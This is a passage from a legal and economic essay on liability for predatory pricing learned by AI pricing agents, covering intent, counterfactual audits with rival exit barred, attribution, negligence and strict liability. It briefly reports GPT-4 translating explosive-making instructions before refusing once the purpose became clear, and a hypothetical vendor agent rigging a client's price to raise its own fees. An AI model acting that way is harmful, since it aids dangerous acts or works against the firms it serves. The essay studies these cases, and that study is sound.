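Intent is hard to infer when an algorithm has an ordinary reward and an ordinary horizon. Every firm may lawfully pursue profit, and a seller has good reasons to care about next year's profit, such as keeping its customers loyal. Designers also choose horizons for technical reasons, as Frick did in using average long-run profit. A court that treated a long horizon as evidence of predatory intent would condemn any seller that sets prices with the long term in mind.

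In the simulation by Pieroth and colleagues, agents with the same reward and horizon drove out rivals at some costs and not at others, so such a design may reveal little about intent. If the same design leads to predation in one market and competition in another, the designer's purpose cannot explain the difference. A designer who knew the firms' costs and had already seen the results would be in a different position, but that would be evidence of what the designer knew.

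When a chain rents its pricing software, two firms each hold part of the evidence. The vendor knows how the agent learns, but it may have thousands of customers and not know that one of them has a struggling rival nearby. The chain knows about the rival but may never have seen the reward the agent is trained to maximise. Gal's account works best where the programmer and the user share a purpose, and here neither may have one.

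### What managers knew

Managers who did not plan a price war may still find out about it. An agent's prices, sales and losses appear in the firm's records, and a manager may eventually notice that competitors keep closing after long periods of low prices. If the manager then leaves the agent running, the firm has now chosen to let the pricing continue.

Inferring intent from what a firm knew fits several existing rules. In the EU, whether an infringement is intentional already depends on whether the firm could have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive. In a 1978 price-fixing case against United States Gypsum, the Supreme Court accepted that acting with knowledge of the probable consequences could establish criminal intent if the anticompetitive effects followed. Chun also treated allegations about what Amazon knew as enough to allege its purpose. A court can also assess knowledge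 without understanding the agent's neural network, because the relevant facts are in reports that people read.

But a firm can still be competing when it knows that its rival will fail. The lower-cost chain that charged €1.84 in an earlier example would have known that the independent was going to close, but it was not sacrificing any profit. Specific intent to monopolise requires a purpose, so a plaintiff would have to show that the managers knew the price made sense only if the rival left.

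It may also be unclear when managers know enough. Suppose 2 per cent of nearby rivals close in an ordinary year, and the chain's agent fights 50 long price wars. Even without the price wars, an average of one of those 50 rivals would close each year, and three or more would close in about one year in thirteen. A manager who saw three closures could reasonably attribute them to chance.

Ten closures would be almost impossible to explain that way, unless the agent had cut prices where demand was weak. If 10 per cent of rivals close in such places, the manager should expect five closures without any predation, and there is about a one in 40 chance of ten or more. To know what the agent was doing, the chain would have to compare those towns with similar ones where it had not cut prices, which it could do only if somebody thought to ask for the comparison.

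If liability begins when managers understand the pattern, a firm can reduce its risk by not studying its agent's effect on competitors. BCLP's advice to look for evidence of intent could lead a firm to stop a harmful algorithm, or merely to write less about it. In Europe, the possibility of fines for negligence weakens the incentive not to look. But negligence does not establish the plan to eliminate a competitor that *AKZO* requires when prices are between average variable cost and average total cost.

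Managers may also discover the pattern too late. It becomes visible after several rivals have closed, and discovering it then will not lead the first ones to reopen.

### Purpose inferred from the prices

Under *AKZO*, courts infer purpose from prices below average variable cost, and under *Spectrum Sports* they can infer specific intent from predatory conduct. Neither case requires written evidence of intent, so a firm could not avoid the inference by leaving the pricing decision to software.

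There is also a good argument that courts lose little without evidence of state of mind. Sethi cites Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought knowing a firm's intent helps a court interpret facts and predict consequences. If that is the main use of intent, a court can study the consequences directly. For agents that learn to collude, Sethi proposes running the algorithm in a controlled simulation to see whether it settles on rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. An expert could test for predation similarly by checking whether an agent still cuts its price when its simulated rivals cannot leave the market.

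The objection is that inferring intent from low prices depends on ruling out other explanations, and software adds two. An algorithm may price low because it is exploring or because an error has gone uncorrected, even when the price is below average variable cost, the lowest band in *AKZO*.

Intent is harder to establish when prices fall between average variable cost and average total cost. If the Commission could infer a plan to eliminate a competitor from the price alone, requiring proof of a plan would have no effect, and every dominant firm would have to keep its prices above average total cost. The Commission therefore needs other evidence, such as the timing of the price cuts or the choice of customers who were offered them.

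The timing of price changes can be misleading evidence of intent. If a station follows the one-cent undercutting rule and returns to €2.00 when no rival is left, its price falls while the independent is open and jumps when the independent closes, as in a predatory price war. The prices would be the same whether a person chose the rule to ruin the independent or to keep up with the market.

The choice of customers can also be misleading evidence of intent. An agent that sets personal prices might offer discounts like AKZO's simply because customers with an alternative supplier are more sensitive to price. If those prices fall between average variable cost and average total cost, the seller may still be covering the extra cost of serving them.

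Evidence of conduct becomes more persuasive when managers have seen what the agent does. Suppose the chain's agent fights a hundred-day price war in one town, the independent there closes, and the chain's analysts report that the low price lost money and would have kept losing money if the independent had stayed. The agent then starts a similar war in a second town where the chain is dominant too, and the managers let it continue. The prices in the first town have several possible explanations, but after the second war the Commission can argue that the managers understood the strategy and adopted it as their own. That would be close to a plan in *AKZO*'s sense, although it would come too late to protect the first independent.

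## Reading a purpose from the learned policy

When no manager planned or understood a price war, the best remaining evidence of its purpose may be the agent itself. In an English murder case, a judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that investigators with access to an algorithm can look inside it. They still need a definition of intention that they can apply to what they find.

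### Definitions that fit software

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He wants to kill Rufus to collect an inheritance. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intended to kill only Rufus.

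The simple version fails if Louis wants both of them dead. He would plant the bomb to kill either one alone, so the simple version implies that he intended neither death. The full definition avoids this problem because it uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the action.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this approach and adds a version that relies only on behaviour. An investigator guarantees the outcome the agent is suspected of pursuing and watches whether the agent does something else. The researchers tested this on agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. When they put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places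 did change course, although the two agents would have been hard to tell apart in an ordinary level.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and goals, but only under strict conditions. The agent must find the best policy after every change to its environment, and it must switch policies only when it gains by doing so. Trained pricing agents meet these conditions approximately at best.

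### Breaking the link between price and exit

Ordover and Willig's economic test has almost the same structure. It checks whether the firm would still have cut its price if the cut had no effect on the rival's exit. But Ordover and Willig assume the rival stays regardless, whereas Ward and colleagues would guarantee that it leaves.

Both versions give the same answer for the two petrol stations. If the independent were certain to stay open, a hundred days at €1.60 would cost the chain €30,000 and gain it nothing. If the independent were certain to close on day 100 anyway, the chain could charge €1.90 until then and save the €30,000. The chain would not start a price war in either case, so its reason for starting one was to make the independent close.

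The answers can differ when a price cut has other benefits. Ordover and Willig's Firm A earned 110 if it cut its price and the rival left, 100 if it cut its price and the rival stayed, and 105 from a milder action with the rival still there. Suppose the milder action would have earned 108 if the rival had been certain to leave, because the deeper cut also attracted customers who became more valuable without a rival. Firm A would then have cut its price even if the exit were guaranteed, so the exit alone does not explain the cut. But the cut is still predatory, because with the rival still there it earned 100, less than the 105 from the milder action. Barring the exit is therefore more useful in a predation case than guaranteeing it, because barring it shows whether the firm sacrificed profit.

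The result also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. The same problem arises with petrol prices, where the chain's sacrifice was smaller measured against a competitive price of €1.75 than against the old €1.90.

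Ashton's definitions, which draw mainly on criminal law, cover more conduct. An agent can directly intend a result if it foresaw the result and had an option less likely to cause it. A higher price almost always makes a rival's closure less likely, so this definition would cover even the efficient chain that charged €1.84 because the independent's costs were €1.85. Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. A person who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this idea to formal definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, without requiring the investigator to know the agent's goals. That would make intent easier to prove, but it would treat much ordinary competition as intentional exclusion.

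### A test with exit barred

An authority could turn the comparison into a procedure with four steps:

1. Take a copy of the agent from the day the price war began and turn off its learning.
2. Build a model of the market, and calculate the most profitable prices with exit possible and with exit barred.
3. Run the frozen agent in both versions of the market to see whether its prices change.
4. Train new agents in both versions, using the original method, and compare the prices they learn.

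The third step shows whether the agent responds to its rivals. The fourth shows whether the possibility of exit influenced what it learned.

The four-round market in *Algorithmic Predation* shows why the calculation needs care. The table compares Firm X's prices from the earlier worked example with a milder second price. For simplicity, the rivals charge 0.85, then 0.84, then 0.80 for as long as they remain.

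| X's prices | Rivals' exit | X's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.55, 1.16, 1.16 | Possible | 0.867 |
| 0.51, 0.55, 1.16, 1.16 | Barred | 0.209 |
| 0.51, 0.55, then the best prices with rivals present | Barred | 0.414 |
| 0.51, 0.64, then the best prices with rivals present | Barred | 0.419 |

When exit is barred and X can adjust its later prices, cutting to 0.55 instead of 0.64 lowers its profit by only 0.005. The cut is still predatory, but the sacrifice is about a tenth of the 0.05 found with the study's own measure, which counts the profit X gives up in round 2 but not the later value of the customers it wins. Rerunning X's original prices with exit barred overstates the sacrifice. X's profit then falls from 0.867 to 0.209, mostly because X charges 1.16 while its rivals are still in the market.

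Such a small difference is hard to detect in a trained agent. In the study's runs with a similar cost advantage, X's learned prices could earn about 0.02 less than the best available profit, even when agents saw only the round number. An agent might therefore learn 0.55 or 0.64 by chance. The authority would have to train many agents in each version of the market and check whether prices differed more between the versions than within each one.

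### What an authority would need

To retrain the agent, an authority would need the training code, the reward, the discount factor, the exploration settings and the original data or simulator. If the seller rents its software, the vendor may hold most of these. The authority would also need the seller's prices, costs and sales, and enough information about its rivals to estimate when they would close.

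Computing time would be a minor problem in a small market. All 1,200 training runs in *Algorithmic Predation* would take about a week on one graphics card. A realistic market would take longer, and it may be impossible to calculate the best prices exactly.

The rule for when a rival leaves the market would be the hardest part to agree on. A price war looks attractive if the authority models the independent as closing after three weeks of losses, but pointless if the chain's expert assumes that a bank will keep lending to the independent.

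The authority should judge what the agent was aiming at using the assumptions under which the agent learned, even if they were wrong. Ashton treats foresight as a question about the agent's own beliefs and argues that a small chance of success is no defence. An assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to hit the target. Likewise, an agent trained against rivals that gave up easily might aim to exclude a real competitor that was never going to leave. But the authority would need a realistic model to establish whether the price war could have harmed competition.

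Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, offer a method that needs no retraining. They take a fixed policy and a model of its environment, and calculate how close the policy comes to making an event as likely as possible:

intention quotient = (chance under the agent's policy − lowest possible chance) ÷ (highest possible chance − lowest possible chance)

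Suppose the independent has a 70 per cent chance of closing under the chain's policy, and other reasonable policies would produce chances from 10 to 90 per cent. The chain's policy is 0.6 above the bottom of a range 0.8 wide, so the quotient is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. The width of the range measures how much influence the agent had, and if it is close to zero the quotient is not very informative. Where the result is inconclusive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues repeat the analysis in similar scenarios. If a car hits a pedestrian, for example, they might ask how the car would have behaved if the pedestrian had been visible earlier.

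The quotient leaves out profit, so it cannot distinguish predation from efficiency. If charging €1.84 was certain to force the independent to close, the efficient chain would score 1 without sacrificing any profit. A low score would be more useful, because it could help a firm show that its agent had passed up many chances to drive the rival out.

### A policy that contains no rival

The procedure is hardest to apply to the agents in *Algorithmic Predation* that saw only the round number and learned a list of four prices. Firm X's list drove out a rival. If an authority froze that list and barred exit, X would still charge the same four prices, so by the behavioural test the frozen policy did not intend the exit.

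The list also lacks two abilities that Ashton considers necessary for intent: observing or inferring the result, and predicting the results of its actions from its own model of cause and effect. It does meet Ashton's definition of a plan, a sequence of actions that someone could predict before the first one is taken. But under *AKZO*, the plan must be to eliminate a competitor, and the list contains no information about competitors.

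Retraining the agents with exit barred would probably give a different answer. Under that condition, the study's equations predict that X's prices rise gradually, unlike the learned prices. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler calculated this benchmark but did not retrain agents to test it. If new agents did learn the gradually rising prices, the possibility of driving out rivals would explain why the original agents learned something else.

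Training can therefore favour a policy because it excludes a rival, even if exclusion is not the policy's goal. Many plants have thorns because thorns deterred grazing animals, but the thorns do not respond to the animals. Similarly, training favoured X's low early prices because a rival left and X's profit rose, but the finished list contains only the prices and not the reason they worked.

The distinction affects what the evidence can prove, though it makes no difference to the rival or its customers. A difference between the retrained agents would support Ordover and Willig's conclusion that the low price was worthwhile only because of the rival's exit. It would be weak evidence of a plan or a specific intent to monopolise, unless a court was willing to look for purpose in the training process as well as in the learned policy.

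An agent that observes its rivals could come closer to aiming at exclusion than one that does not. To test for this, an authority could give the frozen agent a rival too strong to drive out and check whether the agent stops cutting its price. It could also remove the rival early and check whether the agent raises its price at once. The authority could not settle the question from market results alone, because both kinds of agent in *Algorithmic Predation* produced the same regimes.

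Even a responsive agent might not meet all of Ashton's requirements. Methods such as Q-learning estimate how profitable a price will be without separately predicting that a rival will close. Ashton accepts that such an agent plans implicitly, but doubts that an exploring agent intends the results of its actions, since it explores to learn what they are.

### When a pattern suggests the wrong mechanism

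Research on collusion shows that price patterns can easily mislead. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the price wars that followed an undercut looked like punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents and found the same pattern. After one agent was forced to undercut, the other lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006.

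They then froze the agents and tested whether the price cuts worked as punishment. When they forced one agent to raise its price, the other still responded with a cut in 960 pairs. They also traced what each pair would do from all 225 possible combinations of the previous two prices. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same final prices or cycle, so the agents would have returned there after any disturbance.

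Most of the agents also undercut a rival that really would punish them for it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a programmed rival that kept its price high until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price for ever. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents had undercut the rival. When agents from different pairs were matched, their prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

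Effective punishment should make undercutting unprofitable. A single undercut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. But an agent using the best long-run strategy against its partner would have earned 17.5 per cent more profit on average. High prices survived because the agents had stopped exploring and never found those strategies. The software could have represented real punishment, since rules the researchers wrote by hand worked in the same 225-row table.

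These results come from one simple learning method in one simulated market, and they don't show that the high prices were harmless or that the agents' reactions had no effect. When the researchers trained five more pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best strategy fell to 10.4 per cent. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) similarly warn in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* that high or cycling prices may come from the learning algorithm itself and not from a strategy.

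A low price followed by a rival's exit and then a high price could mislead a court in the same way. A useful check would be to measure how often untrained agents produce the same sequence. In the collusion audit, pairs with random policies returned to their earlier prices after 70 per cent of disturbances, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs. Much of the pattern therefore did not depend on learning.

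The audit also makes it harder to infer an agent's purpose from which price would have been most profitable. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were using the best strategy against their partner. The fact that a price war would have been profitable therefore does not alone show that an agent started it for the profit, and an agent might have learned to expect a gain even from a price war that would have been unprofitable.

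### Testing algorithms in simulated markets

Sethi is more optimistic about what courts can learn from algorithms, arguing that experts can examine and test the rules the algorithms follow. The proposals concern collusion and use a different test for each type of software. If programmers wrote the pricing rules, experts would inspect the code. If competitors share a vendor, experts would check whether average prices rise as more firms adopt its software. If each firm's agent learns separately, experts would use the simulation test for reward and punishment described earlier.

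Inspecting code would work for predation too. An expert could easily find a rule that undercuts a named competitor until it closes. The test based on adoption is less relevant, because predation needs only one firm's agent.

The simulation test would need two changes. First, it should compare markets with and without exit instead of looking for a suspicious sequence of prices. The audit shows that even a test for collusion must do more than find a pattern resembling reward and punishment. Second, the simulation should match the costs and customers of the market in dispute. Exclusion in *Algorithmic Predation* depended on the firms' costs, so a regulator could not certify an algorithm as safe or predatory in general.

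Mistakes would also hurt buyers more than in collusion cases. Sethi argues that courts can prohibit the features that make an algorithm collude without losing the benefits of automated pricing. With predation, the suspicious feature is a low price, which buyers want. Besanko and colleagues found that restricting predatory pricing can deprive buyers of the low prices of an early price war. A court should therefore want stronger simulation evidence to stop a price cut than to stop a collusive price increase.

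### What a language model's reasoning is worth

A language-model agent may write down reasons for what it does, leaving evidence that a list of prices cannot provide. Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, by giving it the goal of making a user say "banana". The model hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

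In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had done so, it moved on to "banana". The written reasoning matched a change in behaviour that the researchers could observe independently.

An authority could test a pricing agent in a similar way, without retraining it. Suppose the agent is charging €1.60 and has written that it will hold that price until the independent closes. The authority could rerun it with the same records plus a statement that the independent has enough money to stay open for years. If the agent then raised its price, that would support its written explanation. For this test to be possible, the firm or its vendor would have to keep the original instructions, records and version of the model.

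The added statement might change the price for another reason, though. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added a sentence naming the explosive in English and saying they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. On a simple reading of the behavioural test, this would mean that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for, or that the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

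A sentence about whether a competitor can survive might make a pricing model more cautious because the model associates the subject with competition law. The authority should therefore try several wordings, including one that mentions the competitor's finances without changing its chances of survival. If the price also rose in response to that wording, the model might be reacting to the subject rather than to the prospect of the competitor's exit.

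Written reasoning is much weaker evidence without such a test. In the pricing experiments described earlier, the content of a model's notes depended heavily on the information it received, so a seller could change what its agent writes about without changing why it sets a price. A note about destroying a competitor would also prove little if the agent charged the same price when the competitor could not leave. If the agent wrote only about customer loyalty but stopped cutting prices whenever the competitor could not leave, the court should give more weight to the prices.

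## Holding a firm responsible for what its agent learned

A price can be a firm's act even if nobody at the firm intended its effect. When a driver buys petrol at €1.60 a litre, the petrol station chain makes the sale and keeps the money, whether a manager or a learning agent chose the price. In a predatory pricing case, attribution, meaning whose act the price was, is usually easier to determine than intent because the seller is easy to identify.

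Attribution does not require a court to treat software as a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes reserving personhood for human beings and entities that the law designates as persons, while still letting courts attribute an AI system's conduct to whoever developed, deployed or used it.

### Software as part of the firm

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes AI programs as technologies that people use, so that responsibility always falls on a person or an organisation. American contract law already works this way. Under a Connecticut statute the paper cites, software acting for two parties can form a contract between them even if no individual knew about it. A firm is also liable for what its employees do on its behalf, and Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing an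 employee with an AI agent should not reduce the firm's duty of care.

After Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and lost, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", which are entities that carry on an economic activity, whatever their legal form. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice had to decide how far an undertaking extends. A Latvian company had submitted a tender and, without the company's knowledge, its subcontractor used that tender to prepare the bids of two competitors. As Steptoe's *We're Not Together* explains, the court treated employees as part of the undertaking, so their anticompetitive conduct is the undertaking's own. It treated an independent contractor as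 a separate undertaking because the contractor sells its services on a market for payment, so the client is not automatically liable for the contractor's conduct.

The client is liable only if one of three conditions holds:

- the contractor acted under the client's direction or control;
- the client knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them;
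- the client could reasonably have foreseen the contractor's anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells explains that the rule depends on the contractor's independence, so a client with significant control over its contractor cannot rely on the rule.

By this reasoning, an agent that the chain itself built and runs is part of the chain, since it sells nothing on its own account. A supplier's agent is harder to attribute to the chain, but *VM Remonts* probably gives the chain less protection than it seems to. The subcontractor in that case committed the harmful act itself by preparing the competitors' bids, whereas in predatory pricing the harmful act is a sale at a low price, which the chain makes.

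The supplier's independence could matter more when the Commission has to prove a plan to eliminate a competitor. Suppose the supplier's engineers designed the agent to ruin small rivals and the chain did not know. If a court applied the *VM Remonts* conditions by analogy, it would attribute the engineers' plan to the chain only if the chain controlled them, knowingly joined in, or could have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

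European officials took a firm line on attribution in 2017. In March, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program", as Agence Europe's *Commission expresses concern at possible role of algorithms in facilitating hotels* reported. Later that year Johannes Laitenberger, the Commission's director-general for competition, told a conference that firms cannot "hide behind algorithms", according to Out-Law's *Use of algorithms must respect competition rules, says EU competition official*.

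Vestager's quoted words are about collusion, but Competition Policy International reported that in the same speech she also warned firms against using algorithms to block rivals. The Commission fined Google that year for demoting rival shopping services in its search results. Google had built and run the ranking algorithm itself, so the case is a precedent for holding a firm responsible when its software excludes rivals, though not when the software follows a strategy that nobody at the firm chose.

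### Four ways to deploy an agent

How easily a court can assign responsibility depends on where the agent came from and what has happened to it since. The table assumes that the agent has fought a price war and driven out a rival.

| Agent | Who chose the reward | Who could have known | Who profited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | The firm's engineers | The firm's engineers and managers | The firm |
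| Bought from a supplier | The supplier, perhaps with settings the firm picked | The supplier knew how the agent learned, and the firm knew its rival | The firm, and the supplier through its fee |
| Shared by several rivals | The supplier | The supplier, if it could see every client's prices | The clients that survived, and perhaps the supplier |
| Still learning after approval | Whoever set it up | Anyone who checked it again | The firm using it |

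A firm that builds its pricing agent in-house has nobody else to blame. If one of the chain's engineers adds a bonus for a rival's closure to the agent's reward, the chain cannot avoid responsibility by showing that its directors never heard of it. More often, the relevant knowledge will be split between employees. One knows that the agent gives weight to profits years away, and another knows that the independent is nearly out of cash. A court would have to decide whether those two facts amount to a purpose of the firm even though nobody put them together.

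If the chain bought the algorithm from a supplier, it is still the seller and so is responsible for the price. In *What About Bob*, the American lawyers Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen write that arguably the greatest risk factor under antitrust law is how far a firm is bound by an algorithm's prices, and that the risk is highest when the firm cedes control to a third party's software. Their advice to keep control fits collusion better than predation, because a manager who approves every price in a price war supplies evidence of knowledge that a plaintiff would otherwise lack.

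The supplier is much harder to hold liable. A software company is unlikely to be dominant in petrol retailing, so Article 102 would probably not apply to it. Section 2 of the Sherman Act also covers conspiracies to monopolise, but the plaintiff would have to show that the supplier joined one, and selling the same product to thousands of customers is poor evidence of that.

Most of the existing law on suppliers of pricing tools concerns collusion and was written for tools shared by several rivals. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a pricing tool that pools rivals' commercially sensitive data could amount to collusion. A firm that feeds the tool its data may be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the supplier would pass the data on and was prepared to accept that risk. The supplier may also be liable if it intended to contribute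 to its clients' common aims and either knew of their anticompetitive conduct or could have foreseen it and took the risk. Using public data is lawful. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) adds that how the rules would apply to future tools that learn to coordinate by themselves remains uncertain.

These rules could miss a shared agent that excludes an outsider. In the simulation by Pieroth and colleagues, two agents pushed out a third firm without communicating. If two petrol brands rented the same software and it drove out an independent rival using only the prices on station signs, the brands would have exchanged no sensitive data. If neither brand were dominant by itself, the Commission would have to show that they held a dominant position together.

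Whether the supplier gains when the independent closes depends on how it charges. Suppose it serves both stations on the empty road, and each makes a profit of €200 a day. If it charges €10 a day per station, it receives €20 while both are open and €10 after the independent closes. If it takes 5 per cent of its clients' profit, it also receives €20 at first, but €27.50 once the chain has the road to itself and makes €550. If a supplier on the second contract trained its agent to maximise its fees, it would have chosen a reward that rises when one of its own clients fails. The agent wouldn't even need a price war, because it could set the independent's price too high and let customers go to the chain across the road.

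A firm may test an agent carefully, approve it, and find a year later that it follows a different policy. The approval is evidence that the firm took care at the time, but it reveals little about a later price war. Although nobody chose the new policy, the firm chose to leave learning switched on when it could have frozen the tested version. Attributing the agent's conduct to the firm is no harder than before, but the case for blaming the firm now rests on what it did after the launch.

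### Replacing intent with an objective standard

If a claim requires intent and the agent has none, a firm could escape liability by automating its pricing. Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to prevent this, both familiar from other areas of law. Courts could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they could disregard intent and hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable behaviour. Where the law already applies a stricter standard to people, such as strict liability, Ayres and Balkin would keep it for AI.

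Ayres and Balkin argue that courts ask about a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring people from valuable conduct. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases so that people are not afraid to criticise them. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened, so they see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

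Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, but it fits predatory pricing less well. Low prices save buyers money, whereas false accusations have little value. Fear of a lawsuit can't influence software, but it can lead the manager who sets the software's limits to forbid some discounts, which buyers would then lose.

The presumption about foreseeable consequences is also too broad. It would condemn the efficient chain that charged €1.84 simply because the independent's closure was foreseeable. In a predation case, the presumption would have to be narrower, such as one of an intention to profit from a sacrifice that only the rival's exit could repay. A court would then need evidence of the sacrifice first, and the presumption would add little to that evidence.

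Gervais and Nay propose that a court weigh several factors when deciding whether to treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. For attempted monopolisation, one factor could be whether the agent stopped cutting prices in tests where its rival could not leave the market. This method would avoid treating every foreseeable closure of a rival as intended, but it would make outcomes harder to predict.

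### What reasonable care would require

Under a negligence rule, the chain would be liable only if it had been careless. The California Legislature's analysis *AB 316* lists what a plaintiff must prove in that state: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and an injury that the breach caused. Under this test, developers or users of an AI system are liable if they oversee or deploy it less carefully than a reasonable person would.

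Ayres and Balkin list duties for companies whose language models might defame people, depending on each company's role. Designers should choose training material carefully, test for risks, fix problems as they appear and warn users. A pricing supplier might similarly have to test its agent in a simulated market where rivals can fail, and warn clients if the agent was trained against simulated rivals that gave up unrealistically fast. The chain, which knows the local market, would be better placed to set a minimum price and watch what happens to nearby competitors.

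Negligence law usually deals with events everybody wants to avoid, such as car crashes, but buyers gain from a price war while it lasts. Suppose the independent sold 1,000 litres a day, as the chain did. Over a hundred days at €1.60 instead of €1.90, drivers save €60,000. After the closure they buy 1,500 litres a day and pay ten cents more per litre than before the price war, which adds up to €150 a day. Leaving aside the drivers who stop buying, drivers as a group are worse off only after 400 days of monopoly. To judge how much a careful firm should spend on preventing price wars, a court would need to know how long the monopoly was likely to last, which would reintroduce much of the recoupment inquiry.

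Some precautions cost so little that this calculation is unnecessary. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. A pricing agent can easily obey a floor at average variable cost, because the floor is a number. A rule against pursuing a plan to eliminate a competitor is much harder to follow, because courts disagree about what counts as evidence of such a plan.

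### A duty to monitor

A narrower negligence rule would require firms to monitor their agents after launch. Its main advantage is that managers could no longer reduce the firm's legal risk by not looking, because that would itself be a breach.

The checks would have to be frequent. If the chain reviewed its agents every three months, a price war starting the day after a review could run for about 90 of its hundred days before anyone noticed. An automatic alert would work better, such as one that notifies a manager whenever a station has charged less than average total cost for 14 days in a row. The chain would then have sacrificed €4,200 instead of €30,000, and the independent would probably still be open.

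Most alerts would be false alarms. If 50 of the chain's 1,000 stations triggered one each year because of weak demand or a local promotion, and two did so because of a price war, a manager would review one alert a week and find a price war in one of every 26. A large chain could handle that work, but deciding what the manager must do after each alert is harder. Raising the price every time would end some discounts that were good for drivers, while leaving a low price in place after a review would create a record that the firm knew about it.

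An alert based on average total cost would also miss above-cost exclusion.

### Strict liability and the size of the penalty

Under strict liability, a firm would be liable for its agent's predatory prices no matter how careful it had been. The firm collects the profit from the monopoly, so there is a good case for making it pay for the harm. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means for a learning algorithm. EU law already comes close to strict liability for prices below average variable cost.

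Strict liability for predatory pricing would affect fewer firms than strict liability for collusion. Schwartz (2026) warns that simple algorithms that copy competitors' prices can collude by accident, and that millions of online retailers can set one up with a few clicks. Holding all of them strictly liable for collusion would be a drastic step. Most of those retailers would not face strict liability for predation, because they are nowhere near dominance or monopoly power.

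The strongest objection is that a successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case receives three times its losses, which can deter firms from allowing discounts. Suppose a discount would earn the chain €5,000, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent will cut prices too far and ruin a rival, causing a loss of €200,000. The chain would allow the discount under single damages, which have an expected cost of €4,000, but forbid it under treble damages, which have an expected cost of €12,000.

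One argument for trebling damages is that many offenders escape. If only one in three is caught, trebling them makes the average payment equal to the harm. This argument suits secret cartels better than predatory prices posted in public, although victims of open predation rarely win in court.

Copyright law offers a compromise. Ayres and Balkin note that a plaintiff can prove infringement without proving intent, but that the highest statutory damages, up to $150,000 per work, are for wilful infringement. Antitrust law could likewise award single damages when an agent learned predation without anyone's knowledge, and treble damages when a manager planned the price war or knowingly let it continue. Congress would have to change the law, because treble damages are now automatic. European law already requires some fault before a firm can be fined.

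### Laws and guidance from 2025 and 2026

No court or authority seems to have held a firm responsible for predatory pricing that its agent learned by itself. Recent official action on pricing software mostly concerns collusion.

Chen reports that the US Department of Justice agreed in November 2025 to settle its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Baker McKenzie's *Global Antitrust Enforcement Priorities* describes a settlement that month in which a property software provider had to stop using competitors' sensitive data to set rents. This limits the data a supplier may use but leaves open who is responsible for a strategy that an agent discovers. Baker McKenzie also notes that in March 2026 the department described using algorithms and AI to collude as a "red flag".

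In May 2026, a senior Mexican enforcer said that current law does not allow the authorities to prosecute collusion that an algorithm learns without human help (Vasant, 2026, *Mexican law unequipped to prosecute self-colluding algorithms, enforcer says*). Baker McKenzie reports that the Mexican authority is considering a negligence approach, under which software providers could be liable for failing to prevent collusion even if nobody proves that they intended it. Neither account applies this approach to a firm that drives out its rivals.

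The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, is the one new law broad enough to cover exclusion, though it does not mention pricing. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

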